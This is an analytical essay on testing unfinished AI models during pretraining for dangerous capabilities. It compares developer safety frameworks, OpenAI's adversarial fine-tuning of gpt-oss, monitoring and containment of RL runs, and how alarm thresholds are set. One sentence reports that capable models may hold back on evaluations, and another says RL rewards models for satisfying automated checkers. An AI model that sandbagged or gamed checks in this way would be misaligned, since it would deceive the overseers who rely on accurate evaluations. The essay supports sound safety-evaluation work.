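OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two main levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat, so it needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate for a Critical model. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called this framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and in August it promised to update the framework.

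Under the framework, OpenAI tests every covered model before deployment. It tests earlier only if its forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk while still in development. In that case, it picks a suitable checkpoint, but the framework doesn't specify how far into training that checkpoint should be.

The rules on elicitation are stricter. OpenAI aims to measure everything a determined attacker could get out of the model. Its testers use the strongest settings, the best supporting software available and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, the testers should also consider fine-tuning. Even then, OpenAI regards the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after release. A base checkpoint would be convenient to test in one respect, since it hasn't been trained to refuse.

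Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. If it finds such an internal model between reports, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The policy has no schedule for testing checkpoints during pretraining.

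Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), even in the middle of a training run. It also committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next risk level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over competitors and can't make a strong argument that the risk is contained. In other cases, Anthropic would have more discretion over how to respond to a warning from a probe run than it would have had in 2023.

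The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* comes closest to an early warning. The company sets an alert threshold that a model should cross before it reaches a dangerous level of capability, leaving time to respond before the next round of tests.

None of these rules calls for RL on pretraining checkpoints, and OpenAI doesn't mention any such run in its account of the slowdown in August. But developers publish little about tests on unfinished models, so some may do such runs privately.

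Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. Short runs on early checkpoints of the next model could make such forecasts less speculative.

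### Worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

The closest published precedent for such a test is OpenAI's work on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. Anyone can download the weights and train them further, and OpenAI can't take them back. Before the release, the company therefore wanted to know how dangerous an attacker could make the model.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in hazardous areas, either biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. The training included RL, according to a companion paper by OpenAI researchers. OpenAI did not release these versions.

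The ordinary model was below the High level in all three areas that OpenAI tracks, the third being AI self-improvement. After the adversarial training, OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model was still below High in both areas tested. OpenAI also compared the adversarially trained version with other open models, and on most of the biology tests at least one existing model came close to it without such training. The release was therefore unlikely to add much to what attackers could already do.

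OpenAI's test of gpt-oss is good evidence that a developer can train a model towards a hazardous capability, keep the resulting model secure and use the findings in a real decision. But gpt-oss was a finished model that had already been through RL similar to that used for o3, so the test began roughly where a short RL run on a base checkpoint is meant to end. OpenAI also didn't have to predict the effect of further pretraining, as a tester working halfway through pretraining would.

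The result also depends on the pretraining data, from which OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological material. RL with simple rewards teaches missing facts poorly, so a low score in biology may be partly due to the filter. If a developer adds technical literature late in pretraining, a short RL run done before then could miss a skill that becomes easy to bring out afterward.

Unlike the gpt-oss test, the Astra case in 2026 was a warning during development. But OpenAI attributes the warning to evaluations and doesn't describe any adversarial fine-tuning.

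### Harmless tasks in place of hazardous ones

RLVR depends on automatic checks, but no program can check whether a model's advice would help someone make a biological weapon, and trying out the advice would be dangerous. OpenAI's automated tests therefore measure proxies. For stronger evidence, OpenAI uses methods such as expert testing and laboratory studies, which are far too slow to score the roughly 100,000 attempts in a short RL run.

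A tester would have to train and test on harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks, such as ordinary laboratory problems with known answers. It is hard to know how well skill on the stand-in predicts the dangerous skill. A model might learn to answer written questions about an experiment without being able to help a beginner who is doing it wrong. It might also know how to help but do badly on the questions because they cover the wrong details.

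Computer security is easier to check automatically. A tester can build an isolated network with a known flaw and have a program confirm whether the model broke in. But real targets have defenders, and they don't have a flaw planted for the model to find.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that even on harmless work, agents do substantially worse when evaluators judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. RL rewards the model for satisfying the program, so a probe run could widen this gap and exaggerate the danger.

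The gap matters most for AI research, where much of the work requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's latest tests, models continued to improve quickly on tasks with checkable answers but did poorly at designing new AI evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A probe run on coding tasks might therefore show that a checkpoint could become a strong engineer but reveal little about whether it could choose a good research direction.

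### Keeping the trained copies secure

If the training tasks are close to the real hazard, a successful run produces a dangerous model. With three seeds at each of twenty checkpoints, a developer would create 60 such models for a single kind of task. LoRA reduces the compute these runs need but makes the resulting models harder to contain. A rank-1 update to an 8-billion-parameter model would fit in a file of about 6 megabytes, and anyone who already had the checkpoint would need only that file to recreate the dangerous model.

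The developer can delete each copy after testing it, but also has to control what the model does during the run. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all RL with tools on models at or above a certain capability. The first detectors examine every token the model generates. If staff can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an alert, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

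That is manageable for a short run, especially as generating text takes only about a quarter of the run's arithmetic. Building secure environments is the larger burden, and OpenAI reports that it caused great expense and delay. But a developer that plans large-scale RL on the same model will need these environments anyway, so probe runs would mainly mean building them earlier.

### Why a positive result is worth more

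Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its next model will cross a dangerous threshold, and it does a probe run halfway through pretraining. If the model is going to be dangerous, the run has a 60% chance of being positive. The table shows how the result should change the developer's estimate, depending on how often models that will turn out harmless also test positive.

| Positive results among harmless models | Chance of danger after a positive result | Chance of danger after a negative result |
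|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57% | 4% |
| 30% | 18% | 6% |

In the first row, a positive result raises the estimate almost sixfold, which would justify stronger security and a closer look. A negative result roughly halves it, to 4%, which is still far too high to ignore when the danger is serious. A test that often misses dangerous models can therefore still be useful, provided that nobody relaxes precautions because of a negative result.

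Many harmless models do well on the loosely related stand-in in the second row, so a positive result there means much less. So the usual defense of these tests, that a positive result is informative even if a negative one isn't, holds only when few harmless models test positive. General reasoning ability could easily produce false alarms, since it helps with almost any stand-in. A developer could check for this by running the same test on older models it already knows are below the threshold.

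A false alarm needn't do much harm if the first response is proportionate. Under OpenAI's framework, the safety group can ask for a deeper investigation before it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. A positive probe run could prompt such an investigation.

A negative result deserves more weight if the checkpoint succeeded often enough during the run to learn from its rewards. Another complication is that capable models may hold back on evaluations, as METR notes in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

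### How much margin would be enough?

A developer can allow for later training by setting the alarm threshold well below the dangerous level. Suppose the dangerous level is a score of 70% on a stand-in test. The checkpoint is halfway through pretraining, and experience suggests that doubling the number of tokens adds 5 points. The planned RL run will use 1,000 times as much compute as the probe run, and each tenfold increase adds 8 points. Later training should then add 5 + 3 × 8 = 29 points, so the alarm should go off at 41%.

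The previous generation of models is the best source for these figures. If its checkpoints scored 30% after probe runs and the finished model reached 65%, the developer can estimate that later training adds roughly 35 points. This works only while training methods change slowly. A margin based on GPT-4o's training would have been much too small for o3, which gained far more from RL.

Scores may also jump instead of rising steadily. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its analysis the possibility that relevant capabilities change suddenly with scale. A wider margin protects better against such jumps but causes more false alarms. The developer could instead test more often, or track how fast the score is rising as well as how high it is.

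Publishing results for several lengths of RL run would also help. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 already does something similar for reasoning effort, plotting performance at different levels instead of giving a single score. A curve over RL compute would show whether a checkpoint was still improving when the probe run stopped.

### Current models are hard to measure too

Even the finished models are hard to place on an absolute scale. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, METR (2026) estimated 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is 11 times the bottom, which is about 14 months of progress at the pace in METR's original chart, where the horizon doubled every four months. METR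 attributes the unusually wide range to a shortage of tasks hard enough for the newest models.

METR has since added much longer tasks, but the problem remains. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

Imprecise estimates are a more serious problem for warnings than for research on pretraining. METR notes that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the individual estimates, because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models. The same should be true of comparisons between checkpoints. But a safety threshold is an absolute level, and a developer can know that one checkpoint is more capable than the last without knowing how close either is to being dangerous.

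Outsiders would find it harder still to judge a warning. When METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had affected them. Results from an unfinished model would be at least as commercially sensitive, so the public would probably have to rely on an evaluator with access like METR's to confirm that a developer had run the tests and responded to the results.
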